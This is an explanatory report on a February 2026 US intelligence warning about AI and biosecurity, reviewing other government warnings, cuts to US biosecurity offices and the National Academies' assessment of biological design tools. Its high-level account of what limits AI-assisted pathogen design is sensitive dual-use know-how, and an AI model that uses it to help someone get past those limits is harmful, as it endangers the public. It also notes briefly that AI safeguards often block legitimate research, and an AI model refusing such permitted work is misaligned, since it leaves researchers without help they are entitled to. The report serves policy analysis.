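# The February 2026 US intelligence warning on AI and biosecurity

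## What was made public on February 13, 2026

According to a one-sentence description, US intelligence leaders released a report on February 13, 2026, warning that AI tools for molecular design, simulation and data analysis "could be exploited" to develop or alter biological agents, which are microorganisms, viruses or toxins that can cause disease or death. Biosecurity covers the measures that stop people from using biological materials, knowledge and tools to cause harm. It used to deal mainly with laboratories, dangerous pathogens and the people with access to them. It now also includes AI software, because a program that helps design a medicine may also help someone design a toxin or change a virus.

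That sentence is the only available information about the report. A search of public sources found no text, title, page count or legal mandate for it, and no news coverage from that week. The search was limited, so the report may well exist.

### Looking for the report

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) would be the natural issuer, since it coordinates the US intelligence agencies and publishes their joint assessments. ODNI's newsroom lists the Annual Threat Assessment, the unclassified yearly report to Congress on threats to the United States, but nothing on AI and biosecurity. An archived list, ODNI's *Reports & Publications 2026* (2026), shows five reports on subjects such as surveillance statistics and the origins of COVID-19, but none on AI and biology. However, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026),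 a news release of March 18, is numbered 03-26. This implies two earlier releases that year, either of which could concern the warning.

Specialist publications offer no better lead. The closest item in that day's Pandora Report, a biodefence newsletter linked to George Mason University, is a Norwegian intelligence assessment that advances in biotechnology, AI and big data could make it easier to design new toxic substances and microorganisms. Its wording is similar enough to the American description that the two could have been confused, though there is no evidence that they were. Four days later, Giordano (2026) argued in *The Recent Rash of Biotechnology Risks*, written for the National Defense University, that barriers to biological weapons are falling. Giordano was responding to a store of biological materials in a California house and the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei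 Navalny, and did not mention an intelligence report. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated on November 16, does not mention the warning either, but it is short, so the omission is weak evidence.

People defer to intelligence assessments partly because the agencies have secret sources and check one another's work. Without a public text of this warning, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies agreed on it or one official's office wrote it, so they have to judge its claim on public evidence.

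### What the warning claims

All three kinds of tool are routinely used in medical research. Researchers use molecular design software to generate new molecules, such as a protein that might block a virus or a compound that might work as a drug. Simulation lets them estimate how a molecule will fold, move or bind, so that they can drop poor candidates before making them. Data analysis finds patterns in biological records too large to read through. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of analysing DNA sequences to find the genetic basis of a trait.

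Research and tools are called dual use when they have beneficial uses but could also be used for harm. Software that predicts whether a compound is poisonous helps chemists rule out dangerous drug candidates early, but it might also help someone looking for a poison. This makes the tools hard to regulate. Harvard's Belfer Center, a policy research institute, warns that strict rules could slow American biomedical and AI innovation, while weak ones could allow catastrophic misuse.

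The list of tools in the warning points mostly to biological design tools, specialised AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose molecules or sequences. Large language models, the general systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) credits language models with "meaningful technical guidance" across the process of engineering a pathogen, and biological design tools with designing new proteins and predicting how genetic changes will affect an organism. Roughly, a language model can explain things to an untrained person, while a design tool produces a candidate molecule or sequence that usually takes training to interpret. An experiment in which novices consult a chatbot therefore tests only part of what the February warning covers.

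The distinction between the two is becoming less clear, however. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes AI agents that may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole research workflow. Such an agent could supply some of the expertise needed to use a design tool.

"Develop or alter" covers both making an agent and changing an existing one. Either would take more than software, because the Congressional Research Service points out that someone must still make and test a design to learn whether it works.

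The description omits who might do this, how likely it is and how soon it might happen. Of these, who might do it matters most for policy. A state laboratory already has trained staff and might want better designs, whereas a lone amateur would need help with nearly everything. Restricting access to a design tool might have little effect on the laboratory and be irrelevant to the amateur.

### How to read "could"

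American intelligence analysts have a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's standards for analytic work, ties each expression to a range of probabilities:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
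| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The word "could" is not on the probability scale. An analyst who puts the chance of misuse at 3% and one who puts it at 70% can both write that people could exploit these tools, and ten years without misuse would not prove either of them wrong.

Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, used both kinds of wording before the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18. In the remarks that ODNI published, she said that AI innovation "will likely accelerate" threats in cyberspace. On the scale, that is a forecast of better than even odds. On weapons, she said only that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design", which describes what the technology might do.

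A statement that something "could" happen can still be informative. Gabbard also said that Iran had technology it could use to begin developing a militarily viable intercontinental missile before 2035, should Tehran attempt it. That statement gives no probability either, but it includes an actor, a date and a condition, so readers know what to watch for. The one-sentence account of the February warning doesn't include an actor, a date or a condition.

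Analysts also report their confidence in a judgment, which is separate from likelihood. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. High confidence generally means solid information from several sources, and low confidence means scant or fragmentary information. In the agencies' 2021 assessment of the origins of COVID-19, for example, four agencies thought natural exposure to an infected animal was the most likely origin, but held that view with low confidence. Another thought a laboratory incident was most likely, with moderate confidence.

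A warning that something is merely possible can still be useful. A small chance of very great harm can justify precautions, and officials may want to hear of a danger before anyone can estimate how likely it is. The full February report, if it turns up, may also contain the likelihood terms and confidence levels that a one-sentence description would omit.

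## Other government warnings and the offices behind them

US agencies published several warnings about AI and biology before February 2026, and the head of Britain's domestic security service has issued another since. They broadly agree that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but differ on whether that would be a government with an existing weapons programme, a trained scientist or a terrorist.

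### Warnings from 2024

The most detailed of these documents is also the oldest. LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) wrote *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* for MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government. It examines how AI could help people make biological agents. Their sponsor was the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, the part of ODNI that tracked the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The cover date is February 2024, but the study seems to have come out only that October.

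LaLonde and colleagues found that the easiest tools to use helped the least. Anyone could use a chatbot, but for some research purposes it was no better than an ordinary web search. Specialised biological tools were harder to use but could do more, and the authors saw a real and potentially serious risk in protein design. They judged AI "highly unlikely to provide dramatic capabilities to an unskilled actor".

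Much of their caution concerns what happens after the computer work. Making an agent takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. It also takes equipment, supplies and biological material. Advanced computer tools also require processing power and good data, and working out what a DNA sequence will do in a living organism is slow. They still expected AI to shorten timelines and widen the range of people who might pose a threat, though they didn't expect that range to include many beginners.

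The study also distinguishes three kinds of agent that the February warning groups together. Traditional agents are those that governments have already turned into weapons, or that are dangerous enough as they occur in nature. Enhanced agents are existing ones that someone has modified, and novel agents do not exist in nature. In the study's seven imagined cases, an amateur and a terrorist group each seek a traditional agent, a disgruntled graduate student tries to enhance one, and only a government attempts a novel one. Four of the seven cases involve governments. The description of the February warning uses the phrase "develop or alter", which could refer to any of these kinds, so the danger might come from a handful of states or from a much larger group of people.

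The study is limited as evidence because it rests on a review of the field and invented cases, and it covers only making an agent, not spreading it. Chatbots at the time included the early 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Google Bard, and AI companies have since released far more capable models. MITRE expected the work to date quickly and recommended repeating it at least once a year. It also states that the views are its own and not an official government position, so the study is not a judgment by the intelligence agencies.

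ODNI (2024) released the agencies' joint Annual Threat Assessment for that year on March 11, 2024. The assessment lists possible unintended consequences of AI, including deepfakes, misinformation, and AI-generated computer viruses or "new chemical weapons", but does not list biological weapons (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2024). Two pages later, the agencies wrote that rapid advances in bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing could enable novel biological threats. Bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data, arguably includes some AI, but the agencies did not make that connection.

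This gap is easy to miss because advances in AI and biotechnology were a major focus of the assessment, as Taylor (2024) noted in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, a summary for the American Institute of Physics. The agencies thought the convergence of such technologies was likely to produce breakthroughs, which could create new threats to the United States, but their example of such a threat was an advanced drone. They treated AI in drug discovery mainly as a matter of economic competition with China, noting that it could make finding new drugs faster and cheaper.

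The Department of Homeland Security addressed the subject more directly in a June 2024 report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report, which President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had required. The office warned that AI could lower barriers for people at every level of skill, a broader claim than MITRE's. It also warned that gaps in existing rules for biological and chemical research, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous results more likely, whether intended or not.

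None of these three documents describes a case in which someone used AI to make a biological weapon. They are expert forecasts, which is reasonable for a new technology. But they rely on much of the same research and on similar reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Public American warnings about Chinese research have mostly come from the State Department's yearly reports on compliance with arms control treaties. The department has repeatedly raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions, because the work could serve weapons as well as medicine. Those concerns are about the Chinese government's intentions and treaty obligations. They would be just as serious if the researchers had never used AI, so they provide little evidence of how much difference AI makes.

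### The March 2026 assessment

The next Annual Threat Assessment to consider came out on March 18, 2026, about a month after the February warning. One might expect the agencies to repeat the warning there, or at least to mention its subject. Instead, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published 34 pages without a sentence connecting AI to biological weapons. The relevant passages have changed little since 2024:

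| Subject | March 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and weapons | Unintended consequences of AI could include new chemical weapons | AI has the potential to aid "weapons and systems design" |
| Biotechnology | Advances in four named fields could enable novel biological threats | Advances in the same four fields could lead to novel biological threats, or to accidents that release pathogens |
| Ability to make and use pathogens and toxins | Russia, China, Iran and North Korea probably have it | China, North Korea and Russia probably have it |
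| Iran | Included with the other three countries | Before the war that began in February 2026, had not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes |

The agencies added accidents to their concerns about biotechnology but did not add AI to their list of fields. They also stopped mentioning chemical weapons as a possible consequence of AI. The phrase about "weapons and systems design" is the nearest they come to the February warning, and it appears in a passage on the defence industry, alongside targeting, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles. It could include biological weapons, but in that context it seems more likely to mean military hardware.

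The 2026 assessment's discussion of biological weapons is about governments. The agencies think adversary states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programmes, partly because they believe the United States and its allies have such weapons too. "Probably" means a 55–80% chance on ODNI's scale, which makes this a much firmer judgment than anything the agencies wrote about new technology. Most states with such programmes have developed the weapons for limited purposes such as targeted killings and special operations, although some have also pursued large-scale battlefield capabilities.

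The agencies also wrote that state programmes are pursuing advanced technologies, such as new industrial processes, that may help them make agents for use against crops, materials or people. They acknowledged that dual-use technologies make weapons work harder for them to detect. The lack of public evidence is therefore less reassuring, since a government laboratory using AI to design an agent might look, from outside, much like one designing a medicine.

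The agencies do not mention biological weapons in their section on terrorism. They discuss online recruitment and propaganda at length, and they consider a lone offender already living in the United States the most likely source of a terrorist attack there.

Gabbard's opening statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the same day, which ODNI (2026) published, follows this pattern. She described AI as a technology that is changing the threat landscape and, in a separate passage, said that the threat from advancing biological warfare capabilities continues to grow. She added that North Korea might use its biological or chemical weapons in a conflict or a clandestine attack. She did not link AI to the biological threat. She cited an August 2025 data-extortion operation in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions,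 but gave no comparable case for biology.

The agencies may have left the subject out because the assessment concentrates on direct and serious threats, primarily over the next year, and they thought an AI-designed pathogen was further off. This can't be the whole explanation, because they gave a full section to quantum computing, including the danger from a code-breaking machine that no country has yet built. They may have considered the details too sensitive for a public document, and they offer policymakers more information in a classified setting. They may also have disagreed among themselves, which could have kept the subject out of an assessment that is supposed to reflect their collective view.

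The omission suggests that the February warning was not a joint conclusion by the agencies that an AI-assisted biological attack was close. They would probably have included such a conclusion in their main public report a month later. The omission fits better with a narrower warning about what might become possible, or with a report by one office that the other agencies had not endorsed.

### The MI5 speech

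Britain gave a much more direct warning. On October 13, 2026, Ken McCallum, director general of the domestic security service MI5, gave an annual speech on threats to the country. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), McCallum said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. The headline of CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) shows how serious his warning was.

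McCallum's warning names an actor, unlike the one-sentence account of the February warning. It also goes further than the MITRE study, which reserved novel agents for its government cases. But McCallum was ranking dangers, and "greatest concern" does not mean "most likely". EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that he also said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred.

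MI5 has caught some would-be attackers trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, Reuters reported. This shows that people with violent intentions will turn to AI for help, but not that AI can enable them to make a pathogen. That also requires laboratory work, which MITRE thought would stop most people.

This gap matters more because of the kind of terrorist MI5 often deals with. In the same speech, McCallum said that extreme right-wing terrorism tends to attract young people and spreads online, and that MI5 had recently investigated a 13-year-old, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* (2026). A teenager radicalised on the internet is close to the unskilled actor whom MITRE expected AI to help least. The models had improved greatly since early 2024, perhaps enough to help such a person, and McCallum may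 have had a more capable group in mind. His warning holds only if at least one of these possibilities is true.

Farah Pandith, a specialist on extremism, interpreted the speech sympathetically in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026). Pandith argued that the power AI gives people who mean harm is at an early stage but already evident, particularly because there are so few barriers to using it. Pandith's example was a fake newsreader that supporters of the Islamic State created with AI after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. This illustrates AI propaganda well but is a poor guide to biology, because someone with a computer can make and publish a video without entering a laboratory.

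McCallum also announced the launch of an AI Threat Assessment Centre, as Khanna (2026) reported in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*. The centre is based at MI5 and draws on expertise from other agencies and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. It covers emerging AI risks in general rather than biosecurity specifically. But it brings together people who know what the models can do and people who know what terrorists are trying to do, and neither group could judge McCallum's fear very well alone.

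Between early 2024 and October 2026, the joint US assessment of biology hardly changed, while the head of a close ally's security service publicly ranked AI-assisted biological terrorism first among misuses of AI. The models changed most. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI researchers concluded that the company's systems were approaching what it calls "high" capability in biology, the level at which they would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. MITRE researchers had compared chatbots with web searches more than a year earlier.

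### What happened to the American offices

The United States had been dismantling several specialist centres while Britain was setting one up. In August 2025, Gabbard announced a reorganisation of ODNI that ended the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center as a separate body and moved its core work to other parts of the office. She argued that ODNI had become bloated and planned to cut its staff by more than 40%.

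The centre had sponsored the MITRE study, the most careful public document on AI and biology connected to the intelligence agencies. The study recommended a schedule under which the first update would have been due by early 2025, a few months before the centre closed. It is unclear how much of the centre's expertise survived the move. The closure probably doesn't explain why the agencies left AI out of their biology passage in 2026, because they had also left it out in 2024, when the centre was still open.

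Most public information about the wider cuts comes from an August 2026 Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. Three former officials told the reporters that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity by the end of Biden's term. These staff coordinated the many agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials. The team shrank quickly after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

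In place of the team, the White House relied on a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation RAND, two CIA employees who knew little about biosecurity, and an Air Force doctor who had advised the White House's medical office. Without a clearance, the junior fellow could not have read a classified version of a warning like February's.

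The White House also removed all the staff of its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which was meant to lead the response to a major outbreak, natural or deliberate. The National Security Council closed its health security unit. Reorganisations broke up parts of ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. The administration's budget request for 2026 proposed dissolving Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had written the department's 2024 report on AI.

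The former officials spoke anonymously, saying they feared professional retaliation, so readers can't check who they are or whether they have grievances. But three of the four who described the decline of the White House team had worked for both Biden and Trump, and the White House did not address the reporters' questions about staffing. This makes the general picture more credible, though not necessarily every detail.

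### The partial rebuilding

The administration's early AI policy focused on removing barriers to development, but the administration began to change course in 2026. That spring, a new generation of models proved able to break into computer networks, and officials became more willing to have the government examine models before release. Concern about hacking seems to have drawn attention to biology as well, since the newest models were getting better at advanced biological research.

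The White House revived its pandemic office in the spring as Ebola spread in Africa. By August, OpenAI had briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and Politico had reported a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior official from the Department of Health and Human Services. At the Pentagon, a former leader of Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, was helping to use AI to develop defences against pandemics and biological warfare. Part of that work involves analysing billions of small changes to antibodies to see how the altered antibodies might respond to new forms of the coronavirus.

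Most of these steps are meetings, initiatives and research projects, and none shows that the White House has replaced the team it lost. The briefings depend on what a company chooses to share about its own products. OpenAI's staff know their models better than any official does, and the company has said it wants to give the government a special version for biological defence. Officials need some expertise of their own to judge what such a company tells them.

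Critics object to more than the job losses. No single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity, which includes laboratory security, public health and diplomacy, so someone has to coordinate the agencies involved. A scientist who worked on biotechnology and national security under both presidents said every change of administration disrupts this work, but the latest one was especially disruptive. A former White House expert said officials had "kneecapped themselves" in their ability to make lasting policy, because technical staff are the ones who explain the tradeoffs of each option to political leaders.

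Critics also point to biosecurity funding. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy think tank in Washington, found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term. The administration proposed further cuts, and the council concluded that its funding proposals did not match what it said about biosecurity. The slight fall in spending, compared with the loss of a 30-person team, suggests that coordination suffered more than programmes did.

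Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led the White House pandemic office under Biden, said that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. Friedrichs has an interest in defending that office. But he also said that the federal government needs strong leadership and expertise to balance safety and progress properly, an argument that should appeal to an administration that wants American AI and medicine to advance quickly.

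A White House official responded that the Biden-era policy on screening orders for genetic material was inadequate and technically limited, despite all the staff who had worked on it. The official said that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", and that the administration had been developing policy for more than a year, including in its AI Action Plan of summer 2025. Trump had also told the United Nations in 2025 that he wanted to prevent biological weapons disasters and that AI could help.

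The administration missed its own August 2025 deadline for a better screening policy and still had not produced one a year later. The size of an office is a poor measure of its results, because a small group with authority can achieve more than a large one without it. But even if the old team was too large for what it achieved, the new arrangement has not yet shown that it can achieve more with fewer resources.

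Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks and one of the critics, said that the worst fears are "a ways out" and that the country has time to prepare. Experts told the reporters that moving from computer to laboratory remains a major obstacle, though it could shrink as companies automate laboratories. Rebuilding a specialist team takes time, because the government must find people who understand both biology and AI and then get them security clearances.

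## The National Academies' review of biological design tools

How soon AI could help someone make a dangerous agent depends partly on what biological design tools can already do. The most detailed public assessment of these tools is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in March 2025, eleven months before the February warning. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, non-profit institutions that advise the US government under an 1863 charter. Their committee found that the tools could design simple molecules, including toxins, but not a virus capable of starting a pandemic. Most of the committee's reasons for this conclusion still hold, though AI agents have since made the tools much easier to use.

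### How the committee worked

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the study and also led to Homeland Security's 2024 report. The Department of Defense sponsored the study, according to the National Academies' news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025). In June 2024, officials from the department, the National Security Council and the White House science office told the committee that they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks. The committee then reviewed the scientific literature and held three public meetings between August and October. It heard from experts on the tools, how pathogens cause disease, vaccines, data and computing.

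One co-chair, Michael Imperiale, is a microbiologist at the University of Michigan. The other, Lynda Stuart, used to run the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, which builds some of the leading tools. Stuart therefore knew the technology firsthand, but might also have wanted to keep it widely available.

The committee studied AI trained on biological data, so its work fits the kinds of tool named in the February warning well. It left out general chatbots, except to consider how they might one day help people use the specialised tools.

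The committee examined what the tools can do, using no classified information. It did not assess who might want to misuse them. Intelligence agencies may know more about intentions, but any scientist can check the committee's evidence.

The review's central question was how much AI adds to what a person could do with other available resources, which people in the field call uplift. Biologists could modify organisms long before they had AI, and many natural pathogens are dangerous without any redesign. A tool with alarming capabilities may therefore still provide little uplift.

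### Three problems of increasing difficulty

The committee chose three design problems, starting with a single molecule and ending with a whole virus:

| Problem | Could AI tools do it in early 2025? | Possible scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule, such as a protein or toxin | Yes | Probably local |
| Change an existing pathogen to make it more harmful | Only in part: tools might model a few specific features linked to the trait | Potentially an epidemic or pandemic |
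| Design a new virus | No | Potentially an epidemic or pandemic |

The committee expected any harm from a toxin to stay local, because toxins cannot copy themselves or spread from person to person. Designing a working toxin is still difficult, because the molecule has to meet many requirements at once and the models could satisfy only some of them. They were good at predicting a protein's shape but poor at predicting how it moves and changes inside a cell.

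The finding on existing pathogens is the least clear. The committee wrote only that tools "may be capable" of modelling certain features, and it listed several reasons why they often fail. It also noted that scientists could already predict some individual traits of pathogens without AI, which reduces the uplift from a tool that does the same.

The committee's firmest conclusions were about new viruses. It found no tool that could design one and knew of no dataset that could train such a tool. It also considered a newly designed virus the most serious possibility, because health authorities would know nothing about it when it appeared and would respond more slowly.

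Toxins count as biological agents, so the February warning would have been accurate even if it referred only to toxins. Evidence from 2025 indicated that people could already exploit AI tools to help develop a toxin. Making the same claim about a designed pandemic would have required much stronger evidence.

### Why the harder problems were out of reach

The committee's first reason was a lack of suitable data. AI models learn from examples, and biology has few large collections of good data. The best known is a public archive of protein structures, which Google DeepMind used to train AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Individual laboratories had contributed about 200,000 unique proteins to the archive over decades. Protein shape is also an unusually convenient subject because scientists can measure it directly.

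Nothing comparable exists for how viruses cause disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists deposited more than 15 million coronavirus genome sequences in one database, as the National Academies committee noted, but they measured how the virus behaved for only a small fraction of them. A model trained on sequences alone can learn what viral genomes look like without learning what each difference between them does. Many biological datasets also contain errors and biases, and laboratories record their results in different ways.

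The second reason was that scientists do not understand well enough how biological parts interact. How harmful a virus is and how easily it spreads usually depend on many of its parts and on the body it infects. Human viruses have evolved these traits over hundreds of thousands of years. Some tolerate few changes to their genomes, so a change meant to improve one feature could easily damage another.

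Gene therapy is a useful test because companies have strong reasons to succeed at it. Researchers use harmless viruses that cannot copy themselves to carry treatments into cells, and they have unusually good data on which cells each version enters. Even so, they could not rely on a model alone to design a virus that would reach a chosen type of cell. They had to generate many candidates and test them over several rounds.

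The committee extended this argument with chaos theory, which describes systems where tiny initial differences can lead to very different outcomes. It suggested that the evolution of a new virus might remain unpredictable even with the best AI and the fastest supercomputers. This is the weakest part of its case, because chaos may limit long-range prediction without preventing useful short-range prediction. Weather is chaotic, for example, but forecasters can predict it a few days ahead.

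The third reason was that someone has to make and test every design. Biologists design something, build it, test it, and use what they learn to improve the next design. AI helps mainly with designing and learning, while building and testing still take place in a laboratory. A weapon also requires large-scale production and a way to spread the agent, and the committee thought neither problem had changed fundamentally in recent years.

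The committee wrote that better AI models do not affect the bottleneck in physical production. That seems too strong, because the committee also found that the tools can reduce laboratory testing to a "potentially manageable number" of designs. AI can therefore ease the physical work for someone with a small laboratory, who might be able to test twenty candidates but not two thousand.

### The "if-then" approach

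The committee did not try to predict when these limits would disappear. It recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's centre for testing AI models, watch for particular advances and reassess the risk when one occurred. If researchers collected a certain kind of data, officials would look for AI models with a related ability. If such a model appeared, they would look for signs of dangerous use.

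The National Academies committee gave several examples. If scientists clearly linked viruses' genetic sequences to the severity of disease, officials would check whether AI models could predict or design that trait. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to copy itself, they would assess the risk that someone would use it to develop a weapon.

The approach starts with data because developers need it before they can train a model, so a new dataset may provide early warning. Each new assessment would also consider four factors from the National Academies' 2018 framework for judging the risks of synthetic biology: how easy the technology is to use, how well the result would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how well others could limit the harm.

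This approach has a clear advantage over a warning that something "could" happen, because it specifies events that people can check for and lets research continue until one of them occurs. But officials still have to set each threshold. The committee gave examples without numbers, and it acknowledged that nobody knew how to calculate how much data a model would need.

The same difficulty remained a year later, and several experts were worried about it, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a spring review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Researchers had produced many measurements of what AI can do in biology, but nobody had first settled how much risk was acceptable. Without that decision, officials can't tell from a higher test score whether to act.

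### The first viruses designed by AI

In September 2025, six months after the study came out, researchers announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the viruses worked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in the same month as the February warning, this was the first time anyone had used generative AI to design a whole genome.

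The viruses pose no direct danger to people. They infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to known viruses, as Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, an August 2026 Scientific American article. The researchers had kept viruses that infect plants and animals out of the model's training data.

The milestone makes out of date the committee's statement that no available tool could design a virus, which some readers may have taken to mean that such a tool was many years away. A virus that infects only bacteria does not contradict the committee's formal conclusion, which was narrower and concerned agents that can spread and might cause an epidemic or pandemic.

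It is less clear whether the work should have triggered a new assessment under the if-then approach. The committee's example was a model that could "predictably" generate a new virus. Of the 302 designs, 16 worked, according to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (2026), an earlier review based partly on interviews with 21 experts. A success rate of about 5% hardly counts as predictable, but it is well above the zero the committee had reported. An assessment would have been sensible, if only to decide what success rate would be concerning.

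The experts interviewed for the winter review disagreed about whether models that work with whole genomes were revolutionary or had fallen short of expectations. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that nobody has a good sense of how long it would take to go from early signs of an ability to design viruses to the full ability. It might take six months, a year, or much longer.

The international report states that some models can generate designs for new pathogens that are more harmful than their natural equivalents, which is harder to reconcile with the committee's conclusion. It cites one study for this claim and does not discuss whether the designs would work. Many AI-generated designs fail when scientists test them. The lack of public evidence for dangerous designs is only partly reassuring, because laws, treaties and the danger of publishing harmful information mean that few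 scientists can responsibly look for it.

### Data and biological complexity

The later reviews mostly support the committee's first two reasons. In spring 2026, Teran described progress in biological tools as steady and incremental. A leading protein design program had become about ten times faster, and one group had designed proteins that bind to their targets about as tightly as medical antibodies. But large biological models still did poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Smaller tools built for one purpose generally did better.

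These results matter because the committee's two harder problems depend on predicting the effects of changes to a virus, and designing better proteins does not solve that prediction problem. The comparisons may understate what the large models could do with further training, but they contain no evidence that the models have overcome the limits the committee described.

Some experts doubt that a lack of data is the real obstacle. One told Teran that scientists already have all the data they need and "just need something smart enough to connect the dots". Others replied that the data are too messy and incomplete for that. If the first expert is right, a more capable AI system could make a dangerous advance using existing data, and officials using the if-then approach, who are waiting for a new dataset, would get no early warning.

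Important data are increasingly private. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, attributed large improvements in its design system partly to data it has not released, and pharmaceutical companies have let other developers train models on their own private data. This may keep powerful tools away from people who would misuse them, but it also makes the tools harder for outsiders to assess. The committee considered only publicly available data when it concluded that no suitable dataset was known to exist, so its finding is weak evidence about what companies hold.

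### Laboratory work

Building and testing designs has become somewhat less of an obstacle. For example, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs automated laboratories, had OpenAI's GPT-5 model design and carry out 36,000 experiments. The system used the results of each round to plan the next, a cycle the committee had expected to remain slow.

The result was less general than the number makes it sound. Automated laboratories are good at repeating one kind of experiment, but experts told Teran that most still cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher can. Even advanced laboratories usually need human help. Making and studying a pathogen would involve many kinds of work, some of it dangerous to the people doing it, so success at one repeated task does not show that a machine could manage the whole process.

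Teran expects the most important development over the next two to five years to be automated systems that continuously design molecules, test them and retrain on the results. Such systems would produce the data that biology lacks and do much of the laboratory work, which could weaken two of the committee's limits. They might also remove the need for laboratory expertise, and with it the trained staff who might notice a suspicious experiment.

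The committee had already named better automated laboratories as one of the advances officials should monitor, along with models that need little or no laboratory testing. Neither had arrived by spring 2026, but automation had clearly moved closer.

### AI agents that use the tools

The need for expertise in using biological design tools has fallen faster than any of the committee's three barriers. In 2025, people needed enough expertise to choose the right tool, prepare the data, run the tool from a command line and interpret the results. The committee considered the possibility that AI agents would reduce the need for such skills, but treated it as a future development.

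By June 2026, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), had evaluated seven LLM agents and found that they could perform initial interactions with the tools. This could make the tools accessible to people with less training. Running a program is only the start of a design project, however, and the study did not conclude that the LLM agents could design a dangerous biological agent. It recommended further tests of their design abilities.

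General coding agents have had a similar effect. A researcher can now describe a task in ordinary language and have an agent write and correct the code. Teran found that these agents had made biological software easier to use than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 had. Some developers have been cautious about connecting their models to biological tools, and their safeguards often block legitimate research as well.

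The tools are often easy to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study by Webster and colleagues that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The researchers counted accessibility as part of the potential for misuse, so the two figures are not independent. Another study cited in the report found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

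The Frontier Model Forum said in its July 2026 brief that combining agents with these tools could increase the danger in two ways. Agents could let more people do what experts can already do, and they could help experts do things that nobody can do now, for example by finding patterns in large datasets. The forum warned that testing an agent or a tool on its own could miss what the two can do together.

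The evidence is much stronger for the first danger. An agent can help an untrained person get as far as an expert using the same tool, but even the expert faces the limits the committee found. If a model cannot predict how a mutation will affect a virus, using it more skilfully won't fix that. For now, agents seem more likely to increase the number of people who can design molecules than to make a designed pandemic possible.

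The second danger would become more plausible if agents could improve the tools or overcome the shortage of data. There are early signs that agents can contribute to original science. According to the international report, AI "co-scientists" have reproduced discoveries that human scientists had not yet published. But the forum gave no example of an agent and a biological tool together producing a new dangerous ability. Its brief relies on expert opinion and says most of the risks "may" or "could" happen, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the February warning.

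AI may also be reducing the need for tacit knowledge. The international report describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The test was written, so it measured only what the model knows. Trials with people are the only way to establish whether a beginner could use its advice in the laboratory.

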